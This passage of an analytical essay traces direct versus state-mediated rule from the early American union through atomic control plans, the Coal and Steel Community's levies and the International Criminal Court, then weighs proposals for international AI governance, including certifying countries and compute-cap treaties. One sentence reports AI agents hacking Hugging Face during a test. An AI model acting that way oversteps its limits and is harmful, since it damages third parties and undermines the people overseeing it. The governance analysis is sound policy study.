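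John Taylor, a Virginia planter and political writer, attacked the ruling in 1820. He thought Marshall's doctrine would destroy the foundations of the union, which he called "a league between nations" with a limited power over persons and property (Lenner 1997, *John Taylor and the Origins of American Federalism*). Taylor thus accepted that the union acted on individuals but denied that this made it a national government.

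For decades afterwards the federal government did little with the freedom Marshall had allowed it. Madison's forecast about taxes also held up fairly well. Congress repealed its internal taxes, including the one on whiskey, in 1802 and relied mainly on import duties until the Civil War, apart from some years around the War of 1812. When it levied direct taxes in 1813 and 1861, it offered a discount to states that paid their shares themselves, much as Madison had predicted. The events of 1865 support Brutus, because Congress put a ten per cent tax on the notes of state-chartered banks that year and drove the notes out of circulation.

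In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax because Congress had not divided it among the states by population, as the Constitution required for direct taxes. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, removed that limit for taxes on income. Three-quarters of the state legislatures had to approve the amendment, so the states themselves consented to the kind of tax that Brutus had feared most. In the same year the Seventeenth Amendment gave the election of senators to the voters, and the state legislatures lost the influence over Congress that Madison had put near the top of his list.

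Federal spending was a little under 2 per cent of national output in 1913. According to the Office of Management and Budget's historical tables, it was 3.4 per cent in 1930, over 40 per cent in 1944, about 15 per cent in 1950 and about 23 per cent in 2024.

Federal rules have also spread, even to agriculture, which Hamilton said federal politicians would never want to supervise. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his federal allotment, although he meant to use much of it on his own farm. The Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would affect the national market, which Congress could regulate under its power over trade between states.

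The Court still sets some limits on the trade power. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools as too remote from trade. In 2012 a majority of justices thought that the trade power did not allow Congress to require people to buy health insurance, but the Court upheld the penalty for not buying it as a tax. The 2012 ruling gives some support to Brutus's view that the taxing power allows the federal government to do things its other powers do not.

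### How much of the growth came from direct rule

Brutus correctly predicted that the list of federal powers would stretch, but the states did not run out of money as he feared. State and local governments spent more than twice as much as the federal government in 1913, and their spending has grown greatly since. As Madison predicted, they still employ several times as many people as the federal government, even counting the armed forces. But they have become less independent. Roughly a third of state governments' revenue now comes from federal grants, often with conditions. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold part of the highway money of any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and within four years every state had complied.

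The federal government had direct rule from 1789, so the timing of its growth suggests other causes. The top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918 because the country had gone to war. Spending fell after each world war, but not to its pre-war level. Railways and national markets created problems that no single state could handle. Congress began to regulate railways in 1887, a year after the Supreme Court had stopped states from setting rates for journeys across their borders. During the Depression, voters wanted relief that many states could not afford. Pensions and medical care now take up nearly half of federal spending, and these programmes are popular.

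Direct rule still made this growth possible. Congress pays for old-age pensions with a wage tax that employers in every state send to the federal government. Under the Articles, Congress would have had to requisition the money from the states, and any state legislature could have refused to send it. War, industry and voters' demands motivated the expansion, and direct rule removed the states' power to refuse, which would have slowed it. Nobody can measure by how much, because there is no comparable country that kept the Articles.

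Other federations offer a partial comparison. *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) scored the autonomy of states or provinces in the United States, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Germany and India at ten-year intervals up to 2010. It used a seven-point scale and covered 22 policy areas as well as public finance. In the United States, 89 per cent of changes in control of lawmaking were centralising, and in Australia and Switzerland all of them were. American centralisation was greater in lawmaking than in public finance, so spending figures alone understate it. Across the federations, control of lawmaking shifted most in social welfare, environmental protection and agriculture.

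Canada was the exception. It began more centralised than the United States and became somewhat less so, with as many decentralising changes in policy as centralising ones. All six central governments can make laws that bind individuals, though in Germany the states administer most of them. Direct rule therefore need not lead to centralisation. Dardanelli and colleagues expected Canada to differ because it contains more than one nation, and many people in Quebec identify with their province first. This would fit Hamilton's argument about local attachment, though he did not foresee that the attachment would have to last for generations. Dardanelli and colleagues also conclude that constitutional design affects the tools of centralisation more than its direction or extent, which suggests that careful drafting may do little to contain a central government. But their sample includes no league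 without direct rule, so it cannot show how much difference direct rule makes.

### Riker and Deudney on the early union

The political scientist William Riker thought the United States was a politically centralised federation from its founding, according to *Origin, Operation, and Significance* (Volden, 2004). He explained federations as bargains in which some politicians want to extend their territory without conquest and others accept because of a military threat or opportunity. The entry *Riker, William H* (2022), from the Center for the Study of Federalism, reports that he saw strong centralising forces in Madison's original design and regarded political parties as the only check on them. A national leader who depends on state party organisations to win elections cannot easily override the states.

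Daniel Deudney, a theorist of international relations, disagreed about what the early union was. In *The Philadelphian System* (1995), he described it as a distinct kind of order, between the anarchy of independent states and the hierarchy of a single state. Its members had joined together to avoid war with one another but kept the centre too weak to dominate them. Control of weapons was an important part of this. The states had their militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860. Deudney saw the arrangement as stable enough to last for more than seventy years, and not just a stage on the way to a nation-state.

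The two accounts lead to different readings of 1861. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that politicians who kept losing to the Democrats had promoted the issue of slavery because it could split the Democratic majority. It did so in 1860, when Lincoln won with about 40 per cent of the vote. On this reading, secession was a political crisis inside an existing federal state whose main national party had broken apart. Deudney sees the war as the end of the older order. Westward expansion had upset the balance between free and slave states, and the union that emerged from the fighting was much more like an ordinary state.

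Deudney's account better explains why the federal government remained so small while it had few soldiers of its own, and Riker's better explains why Marshall's Court could rule for the bank with no army behind it. Neither supports Madison's calculation about armed resistance. He had assumed that all the states would stand together against the union, but in 1861 they fought each other, and most of the population lived in states that sided with the federal government. By 1865 the Union had about a million soldiers, more than three per cent of the country's 1860 population and over three times the share he had thought possible. The militias did not remain a counterweight either, because Congress brought them largely under federal control as the National Guard in 1903 and 1916. But if Deudney is right about what ended the early order, Brutus was wrong about the cause. That order broke up in a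 war over slavery, when the federal government still collected most of its money from merchants at the ports and had hardly begun to tax farmers.

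## Plans and bodies that applied direct rules across borders

The Americans who adopted direct rule in 1789 already had a common Congress and had recently fought a war together. After 1945, lawyers, officials and campaigners proposed using the same method between countries that had just been fighting each other. The world federalists' plans for a world government were never carried out, nor was an American plan for an international atomic authority. The European Coal and Steel Community was established, however, and from 1953 it taxed companies in six countries. The International Criminal Court has been able to try individuals since 2002. All four schemes were designed to apply rules directly to people or firms, but they differed in who would carry out a decision, and therefore in what a government had to do to stop it.

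### World law for individuals

In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), the Hungarian-born publisher Emery Reves argued that war has one cause, which is contact between sovereign groups that have no common law above them. He argued that tribes, cities and feudal lords had each stopped fighting once they came under a higher law, and that war then moved up to the next level of sovereign units. Because a treaty leaves those units in place, he expected the new United Nations to fail as the League of Nations had. He believed that only law that bound individuals everywhere could keep the peace. The book came out shortly before the bombing of Hiroshima and sold very widely after it, and Albert Einstein was among those who recommended it.

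Reves made a stronger claim than Hamilton needed. Hamilton's argument about enforcement could be right even if many neighbours live in peace without a common government, as the United States and Canada have long done. A common government does not guarantee peace either, as the American Civil War showed.

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, who taught law at Harvard, turned the idea into an article-by-article revision of the United Nations Charter in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). Every nation would disarm over about a decade and keep only police for internal order. The United Nations would get inspectors, regional courts and a standing Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes a General Assembly chosen by voters instead of governments, and courts that could try even a head of government.

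Under this plan, if a factory manager hid bomb parts from the inspectors, a United Nations prosecutor would charge him personally in a United Nations court. To protect him, his government would have to obstruct the court's officers openly, and it would have no army to resist the Peace Force. On paper, the plan meets Hamilton's conditions for direct rule better than any other international proposal of the period.

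Clark and Sohn made two exceptions. To avoid a large world tax office, they had each nation collect certain taxes itself and pass them to the United Nations, up to a total of 2 per cent of world output. A government could therefore deprive the organisation of money by failing to collect them. They also kept penalties against nations in case a whole government defied the plan, beginning with economic sanctions and using the Peace Force as a last resort.

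The plan also needed the consent of the governments it would disarm. It could take effect only after a large majority of nations, including the most populous, had ratified it, so a great power could block it by not ratifying.

### Niebuhr's reply

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted that any constitution could solve this problem. Niebuhr (1942) had divided the planners of the postwar peace into idealists, who wanted a single world government, and realists, who doubted that anyone could form one. In "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949, he argued that people cannot create a government simply by decreeing one, and that a government has only limited power to hold a community together.

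Niebuhr thought most people obey the law because they already belong to a community and share some idea of justice, and that police can deal only with the few who don't. He compared police power to an arm of the community's body, which cannot put the body back together if it is in pieces. World federalists liked to cite the Philadelphia convention of 1787, but Niebuhr pointed out that the Constitution's preamble promised a "more perfect" union. The Americans had already formed a union while fighting a common enemy.

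He also considered what might bind the world together, including trade, a sense of duty to other people and the fear of atomic war, and judged all of these too weak. On the fear of atomic war, he argued that peoples have often united against a common enemy, but never out of fear of each other.

This is a convincing account of why the United States and the Soviet Union would not accept a common government in 1949, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because law and community can strengthen each other. Hamilton expected Americans to grow attached to the union by dealing with its officers and courts in everyday life. Niebuhr accepted that a government can strengthen a community that already exists. But he offered no way to measure beforehand whether a community is strong enough, so anyone can explain a union's success afterwards by saying that its community was.

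Niebuhr's argument also depends on how much a government would do. A world assembly that disarms nations and commands the only army needs far more trust than a body that collects a small tax from steelworks. Six European countries agreed to the latter only two years after he wrote. He could have answered that they had a common enemy in the Soviet Union.

### An authority that would run the mines itself

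In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and flood-control agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, supplied much of the technical reasoning. The result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

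The consultants rejected a scheme in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The same uranium and many of the same plants could be used to produce either electricity or weapons. An inspector in a national plant would have to notice small losses of material and guess what the government intended to do with the material, while the government would have strong reasons to mislead him. National programmes would also keep competing, and each would bring its country closer to a bomb.

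The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out all the dangerous activities itself. It would own or lease the uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made material usable in bombs, and research atomic explosives so that its staff knew what to look for. Nations and firms could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be committing a violation, whatever the purpose.

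The Authority would not have to judge anyone's motives, as Congress had to with its requisitions, because the forbidden act was visible and could never be innocent.

Because the Authority would own the plants and have its employees inside them, a government that wanted to defeat the system would have to act first, by seizing a plant or building a secret one. Neglecting to pass a law or make an arrest would not be enough. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among several countries so that no nation could gain an overwhelming lead by seizing those on its own territory.

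But the Authority would have no army, and its guards could not hold a plant in Russia or America against the national forces. A seizure would give other governments a clear warning and some time to respond, and the consultants thought no control system could offer more than that. In Hamilton's terms, they had made passive non-compliance very difficult but left the great powers to deal with open resistance.

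### Baruch's penalties and the veto

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but insisted on penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946 he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their right to veto its decisions in cases of atomic violations. He also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

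Acheson thought the emphasis on punishment was a mistake. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, punishing it would mean a world war, whether or not the Security Council had voted for one. If a small country broke the agreement, the great powers could usually deal with the violation, provided they agreed. Removing the veto would therefore add little force, and it would give the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse. Baruch replied in effect that a treaty without a penalty was only a promise, and that governments should know the consequences in advance. The committee that drafted the 1781 amendment to the Articles had made the same argument about advance warning.

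Acheson had the stronger argument on enforcement. Abolishing the veto changes who may authorise force, but somebody must still fight the offender. Baruch's clause would have mattered most when a great power wanted to shield a smaller ally.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned atomic weapons and required governments to destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would then pass its own law to punish violators. This was almost purely legislation for states, because it left enforcement to the governments most likely to break the treaty. The Soviet Union later offered to accept periodic inspection, but it never agreed to let an international body own its mines and plants.

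On 30 December 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

Baruch's additions made the plan easier to refuse, but it would probably have failed without them. Soviet leaders also objected that foreigners would control an important part of their economy. They disliked the timetable, under which the United States would keep its bombs until controls were working, while other countries would open their mines to the Authority earlier. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. He probably would not have stopped that programme in return for the consultants' original version. The American Senate might not have approved international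 ownership of American plants either.

### Levies and fines on coal and steel firms

In 1951 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed to place their coal and steel industries under common rules, partly so that Germany could not again use these industries to prepare for war. Under the European Communities' *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), a High Authority of nine members ran the Community. The governments appointed most of the members but could not instruct them. A Council of one minister from each government had to approve some of the High Authority's measures. Under Article 14, a "decision" of the High Authority was binding in every detail, whereas a "recommendation" bound its recipient to an aim but let it choose the means.

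Article 49 of the ECSC Treaty let the High Authority tax coal and steel production. Article 50 capped the rate at 1 per cent of the average value of the products unless two-thirds of the Council agreed to more. *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC* (1952) put the tax into effect. The rate began at 0.3 per cent in January 1953 and rose by 0.2 points every two months until it reached 0.9 per cent. From February, each firm had to report its previous month's output directly to the High Authority's Levy Office by the twentieth. Late payers owed an extra 1 per cent a month.

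At the full rate, a firm with output assessed at 1,000,000 francs owed 9,000 francs. It owed this whether or not its national parliament approved, so the High Authority had the kind of income that Congress had failed to get under the Articles. The High Authority had cut the rate to 0.35 per cent by July 1957, according to CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953–2002)*, and the rate stayed above zero until 1998.

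The High Authority could also fine firms. The treaty set a maximum for each offence:

| Article | Offence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Withholding information or knowingly giving false information | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each further day |
| 54 | Using outside money for an investment that the High Authority had barred from it | The sum improperly spent |
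| 58 | Exceeding a production quota in a crisis | The value of the excess output |
| 59 | Disobeying production or delivery orders in a shortage | Twice the value of the goods not made or diverted |
| 64 | Breaking the pricing rules | Twice the value of the sales, doubled for a second offence |
| 65 | Forming a cartel | Twice the turnover in the products concerned, or 10% of annual turnover if the aim was to restrict output, technical development or investment |
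| 68 | Failing to follow a recommendation on unfairly low wages | Twice the labour costs saved |

Separate penalties applied to unauthorised mergers. Turnover included only sales of coal and steel, so a firm that also built ships paid nothing on its ship sales.

Before imposing a fine, the High Authority had to hear the firm, which could appeal the fine to the Community's Court of Justice (Article 36). Under Article 92, if the firm still did not pay, a minister in its country confirmed that the decision was authentic and added the national order for enforcement. Local officers then collected the debt through the country's ordinary legal procedure. The minister had no right to reconsider the fine, and only the Community's Court could suspend enforcement. The High Authority could also withhold any money it owed the firm.

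A Turin partnership, Macchiorlati Dalmas, tested much of this procedure. In February 1959 the High Authority set the amount of the levies the firm had failed to pay. It later demanded 7 million lire in surcharges for late payment, having already reduced them by 2 million. *Macchiorlati Dalmas & Figli v High Authority* (1965), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities, records the firm's reply that officials had promised at a meeting to drop the surcharges if it paid the arrears. The firm also complained that rounding had increased its debt by 0.83 lire. The judges found no valid promise, rejected the appeal and ordered the firm to pay the costs. The process took six years, but Italy did not have to pass a law or take either side.

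The High Authority could check what firms told it, because Article 86 gave its inspectors the same powers as national tax officers. In another Italian dispute before the Court of Justice of the European Communities, officials used a plant's electricity consumption to calculate that it owed contributions on 24,425 tonnes. They sent a provisional bill for about 161 million lire and warned that they would issue an enforceable decision if the money did not arrive within 25 days.

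This was not quite direct rule in Hamilton's sense, because a government could still have blocked a fine if its minister never certified the decision or its officers never collected the money. But a minister who withheld a signature would have broken a plain duty in a particular case, which is much easier to see than a legislature's failure to pass a large enough tax.

The High Authority had little power over a government that failed to meet its obligations. Under Article 88 it could declare the breach and set a deadline, and the government could appeal to the Court. If the government still did not comply, and two-thirds of the Council agreed, the High Authority could withhold payments due to that state or let other members depart from the common-market rules to offset the harm. Hamilton left peaceful penalties like these out of his choice between courts and arms. If the penalties failed,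 the treaty only required the High Authority to bring the matter before the Council.

### Rules that governments did not want enforced

The treaty's powers over firms looked strong, but Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". Firms had to publish their prices and keep to them. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms broke the pricing rules more often than they followed them. It then tried to allow prices up to 2.5 per cent above or below the published ones, but French and Italian producers challenged this in the Court and won.

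Governments were often involved too. France kept controlling domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty and gave its steelmakers cheap loans. Germany was slow to break up its concentrated steel industry. Alter and Steinberg explain that governments cared most about national jobs and growth and preferred separate markets to real competition. They conclude that the rules were enforced only as far as member countries wanted.

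That conclusion fits the pricing rules better than the levy, although the formal power to fine was the same for both. The levy was a tax of less than 1 per cent, so governments had little reason to defend a firm that paid late. Real price competition threatened national industries, so governments had reason to tolerate or help firms that broke the pricing rules.

### The coal crisis of 1958 and 1959

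By the late 1950s Europe had too much coal. Buyers were switching to cheap American coal and imported oil, and stocks at the Community's mines rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958. Belgian mines, many of them old and expensive to run, were affected most.

If demand fell and the High Authority found a "manifest crisis", Article 58 allowed it to set a production quota for each firm and fine any firm that exceeded it. It first needed the Council's consent, which under Article 28 normally required a majority of the six governments, including at least one whose country produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the votes were equal, the proposal could still pass on a second reading with the support of two governments whose countries each produced that share.

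The High Authority asked for quotas and limits on imports. On 14 May 1959 France, Germany and Italy voted against the plan, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it, according to Laybourn's report for *Le Monde*, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). The three votes in favour were not enough with both France and Germany opposed, but either country could have saved the plan by changing sides. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) states that all six governments opposed direct intervention, but Laybourn's report dates from the time and gives the votes, so it is more reliable on this point.

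The governments had different reasons. Germany feared central planning. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, said a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms, although Article 58 gave it that power. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported before the vote that the French had hinted they might not obey production limits, because these would only export unemployment from Belgium to France.

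Because Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the others, the Council agreed to raise the aid fund for Belgian miners on short time from 2 to 5 million dollars and let the Belgian government subsidise its coal. The High Authority then had to deal with the crisis country by country.

No firm ever received a quota, so the episode does not show that quotas on firms would have failed. The governments used their vote under the treaty to block the quotas, so they had no need to obstruct enforcement. The High Authority could levy its small tax alone, but it needed the governments' permission for its most painful measure. De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, similarly finds that constant consultation with the Council made the High Authority less independent in practice than it was on paper.

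The Council agreed to compulsory quotas for steel in the early 1980s, after governments had tried to handle a long slump by themselves. Alter and Steinberg report that compliance was still a problem because governments kept rescuing their own steelmakers. Fines deter a firm much less if its government will cover the losses.

### A criminal court without police

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, gives it jurisdiction over individuals and denies immunity to heads of state. The prosecutor requests a warrant, and the Court's judges decide whether to issue it. The Court has no police, so it relies on governments to find the suspect and hand him over.

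Antonio Cassese, the first president of the earlier tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, said that such a court needs state authorities as artificial limbs to walk and work. The international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog quotes the remark in warning that the Court could fail because so many of its warrants have not been carried out.

By June 2024, the judges of the International Criminal Court had issued 49 arrest warrants, according to the Court's *The Court Today* (2024). The Court counted 21 as implemented and had withdrawn seven because the suspects had died, while 20 suspects were at large. All nine people it had summoned without a warrant came voluntarily. By early 2026, the judges had issued more than 60 warrants and 32 suspects were at large, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. Some of these suspects have evaded arrest for many years, but they now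 also include sitting leaders of powerful states.

Arrest can be quick if the government is willing. Judges at the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Khaled El-Hishri, a Libyan accused of war crimes and crimes against humanity, on 10 July 2025. Germany handed him over on 1 December, and he had his first hearing two days later, according to a news report reproduced by Case Western Reserve University (2026). El-Hishri was a foreigner in Germany, and Germany had no interest in protecting him.

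In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Mongolia, a member of the Court since 2002, had a duty to arrest him when he arrived in Ulaanbaatar in September 2024, but gave him a ceremonial welcome instead. A government spokesman pointed to the country's dependence on its neighbours for energy, and Mongolia argued before the Court that Putin had immunity as a head of state.

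The judges rejected that argument in October 2024. They found that Mongolia had failed in its duty and referred the matter to the assembly of member states. The assembly could criticise Mongolia, but the Rome Statute gave it no penalty to impose. Hungary went further the next year by receiving the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite a warrant, and announcing that it would leave the Court. South Africa and Jordan had earlier let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visit without arresting him. Hamilton's warning that the guilt of all would become the security of all applies here, although each of these governments also had its own reasons.

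Warrants can have some effect without an arrest. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in August 2023, after months of argument in South Africa over whether the government would have to detain him. But he can still govern Russia, and the Court cannot try him on those charges unless he is in custody.

A change in domestic politics can matter more than anything the Court does. In March 2025, after former president Rodrigo Duterte's family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague, even though he had taken the country out of the Court in 2019. In Sudan, the army removed al-Bashir from power in 2019 and detained him, but no government has handed him over. In January 2026 the Court's deputy prosecutor was still urging Sudan to act against him and two former ministers, according to Case Western Reserve University.

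The Court also has no income of its own. Its budget for 2024 was about 187 million euros, most of it from contributions it requests from member governments. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the assembly. Although the Court can charge a president with a crime, it relies on something very like requisitions to pay its judges. The High Authority, by contrast, had its own tax, but a Council could refuse its most important proposals.

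### Borrowed officers

The Coal and Steel Community and the Criminal Court show that an authority can bind persons directly and still depend on governments to enforce its decisions. The American union had the same problem in 1783, when the owners of the *Lusanna* held a judgment against named captors that no officer of the union could enforce.

Hamilton's test is whether a government can defeat a rule by doing nothing. By this test, the Criminal Court's warrants are little better than requisitions. Its judges can accuse someone without a further vote by any government, but they cannot try him until a government acts on the warrant. The Community's levy comes much closer to passing, because firms reported and paid without their governments' help, and national officers became involved only if a firm refused. The atomic authority would have passed as long as governments let it keep its plants.

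Hamilton's scheme allowed for borrowed officers, since it relied on state magistrates too, but the new union could use its own marshals if the states did not cooperate. The High Authority and the Criminal Court had no officers of their own to use instead, so a government's cooperation depended largely on what it thought of the person or firm concerned. Italy had little reason to defend one partnership that had not paid its surcharges, and Marcos had little reason to protect Duterte. Governments have been much less helpful when they valued a national industry, or when the suspect was a powerful ally or the head of the government itself.

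Giving the International Criminal Court its own police would solve only part of this problem. The police could probably arrest a militia leader hiding in a country that tolerated their presence, but to arrest Putin in Moscow they would have to defeat the Russian army. Hamilton assumed that a union could seize a person without fighting his community. That assumption holds for a farmer or a steel merchant, but not for someone a state will use its army to protect.

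## Whether a global AI body with direct authority would escape the problem

Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models, could be as easy to reach as the Turin steel firm or as hard as Putin. Most are private companies with customers and suppliers abroad, but the strongest are in the United States and China, which have reasons to shield them and are too powerful for anyone else to coerce.

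### What exists in late 2026

No global body can give a binding order to an AI developer. The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the UN with a leading role, but the measures it lists for civilian AI, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on ethics and a new child safety pledge, are voluntary.

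Pressure for something stronger grew after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test that summer. In September the UN panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk campaign group (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better incident disclosure. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

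Former officials and lawyers have also argued for stronger rules. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out that governments have managed global risks before, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü ran the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, before another accident forces them to act.

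### Whom the proposals would bind

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by function, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions or doing research jointly. Another way to sort them, suggested by Hamilton's argument, is by whether states or individuals have to obey.

Some proposals need no global body. Aguirre asked every country to license developers itself, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Each government would govern its own firms directly, but nothing would compel a government to adopt these rules.

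Other proposals leave open who would have to obey. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that governments have the power to block dangerous models, with a coalition of democracies coordinating the rules. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replied that the risks do not stop at the coalition's borders, and wanted a body with wider membership to have authority "to certify, and where necessary restrict" the most dangerous systems. That could mean ruling developers directly, but Ryan did not explain what the body would do if a government shielded a developer.

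### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out a scheme for binding governments in much more detail. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of firms. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the organisation's minimum standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. As an example, they suggested that each country might have to license:

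- the development and release of models that take more than, say, 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. These are the individual calculations that chips perform.
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute.
- data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

If a company broke these rules, its own government would penalise it. If the government failed to enforce them, the country could lose its certificate. Other members would then refuse to import products that relied on its AI and could stop selling it specialised chips.

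Trager and colleagues borrowed this approach partly from civil aviation. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards. If a country does not, the regulator can ban its airlines from operating in the United States.

These peaceful penalties could be much stronger than anything the Confederation had, because few countries can make advanced chips. The scheme also addresses the weakness of Madison's trade ban of 1781, which each state had a reason to break. Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that refused to enforce them could lose its own certificate. This resembles Madison's remedy of coercing the neighbours too, but without naval force. They acknowledged that this would take more political will to launch, and that if a key country left, others might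 follow until the arrangement weakened or collapsed.

A trade ban still punishes a whole country, including any developers that obeyed the rules, which was Madison's objection to compelling states.

The organisation would inspect a company only if the company's home government asked it to, mainly to help countries that could not afford a capable regulator of their own. Any penalty would come from that government. Trager and colleagues avoided routine international inspection of the leading developers because inspectors might learn technical secrets and spread them. They mentioned making such inspection a condition of trade, but warned that this would be controversial and could make certification less attractive. They also left out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

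Certifying countries also requires some agreement about what their laws should contain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions (2026)* finds that countries differ even in how they prohibit things. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only outright bans, while others allow an activity under certain conditions. An agreement drafted in one style would not fit neatly into the law of a country that uses the other. Trager and colleagues would let governments choose their own methods of meeting the standard, which helps with this mismatch but makes it harder to judge whether a country has complied.

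In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested starting with a few major players and letting the trade restrictions draw in the rest. No group of countries has yet done so. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* page lists the problems its researchers took up next, including how to verify international agreements and share the benefits of AI. Verification would matter under any of these schemes, because a certificate offers little assurance if a government can hide its largest data centres.

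### A draft treaty between the United States and China

Some draft treaties would limit AI training itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.

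The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a strict limit given that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half its peak speed, a group of exactly that size would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could not easily exceed that limit in secret with a single small cluster.

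The draft is partly a rule for governments, since each would have to ban the prohibited training in its own law and punish offenders. But for a run that needs permission, the home government's consent would not be enough. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it started, and either country's inspectors could refuse. An international technical body could also order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. This comes close to direct rule, although the draft leaves it to governments to punish a developer who ignores the order.

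If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could then call an inspection, and the accused would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI facilities.

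Countries could also take Protective Actions against non-members. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack it if there were credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues insist that force should be a last resort and should stop once the danger has passed.

The draft accepts more openly than most plans for international bodies Hamilton's conclusion that a rule addressed to governments may ultimately require force, and it tries to limit that force. Members would promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. That promise is the weakest part of the plan, because the country under attack would either never have made it or have already broken other parts of the treaty. Hamilton's warning that such fights escalate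 applies here.

### A body that does the work itself

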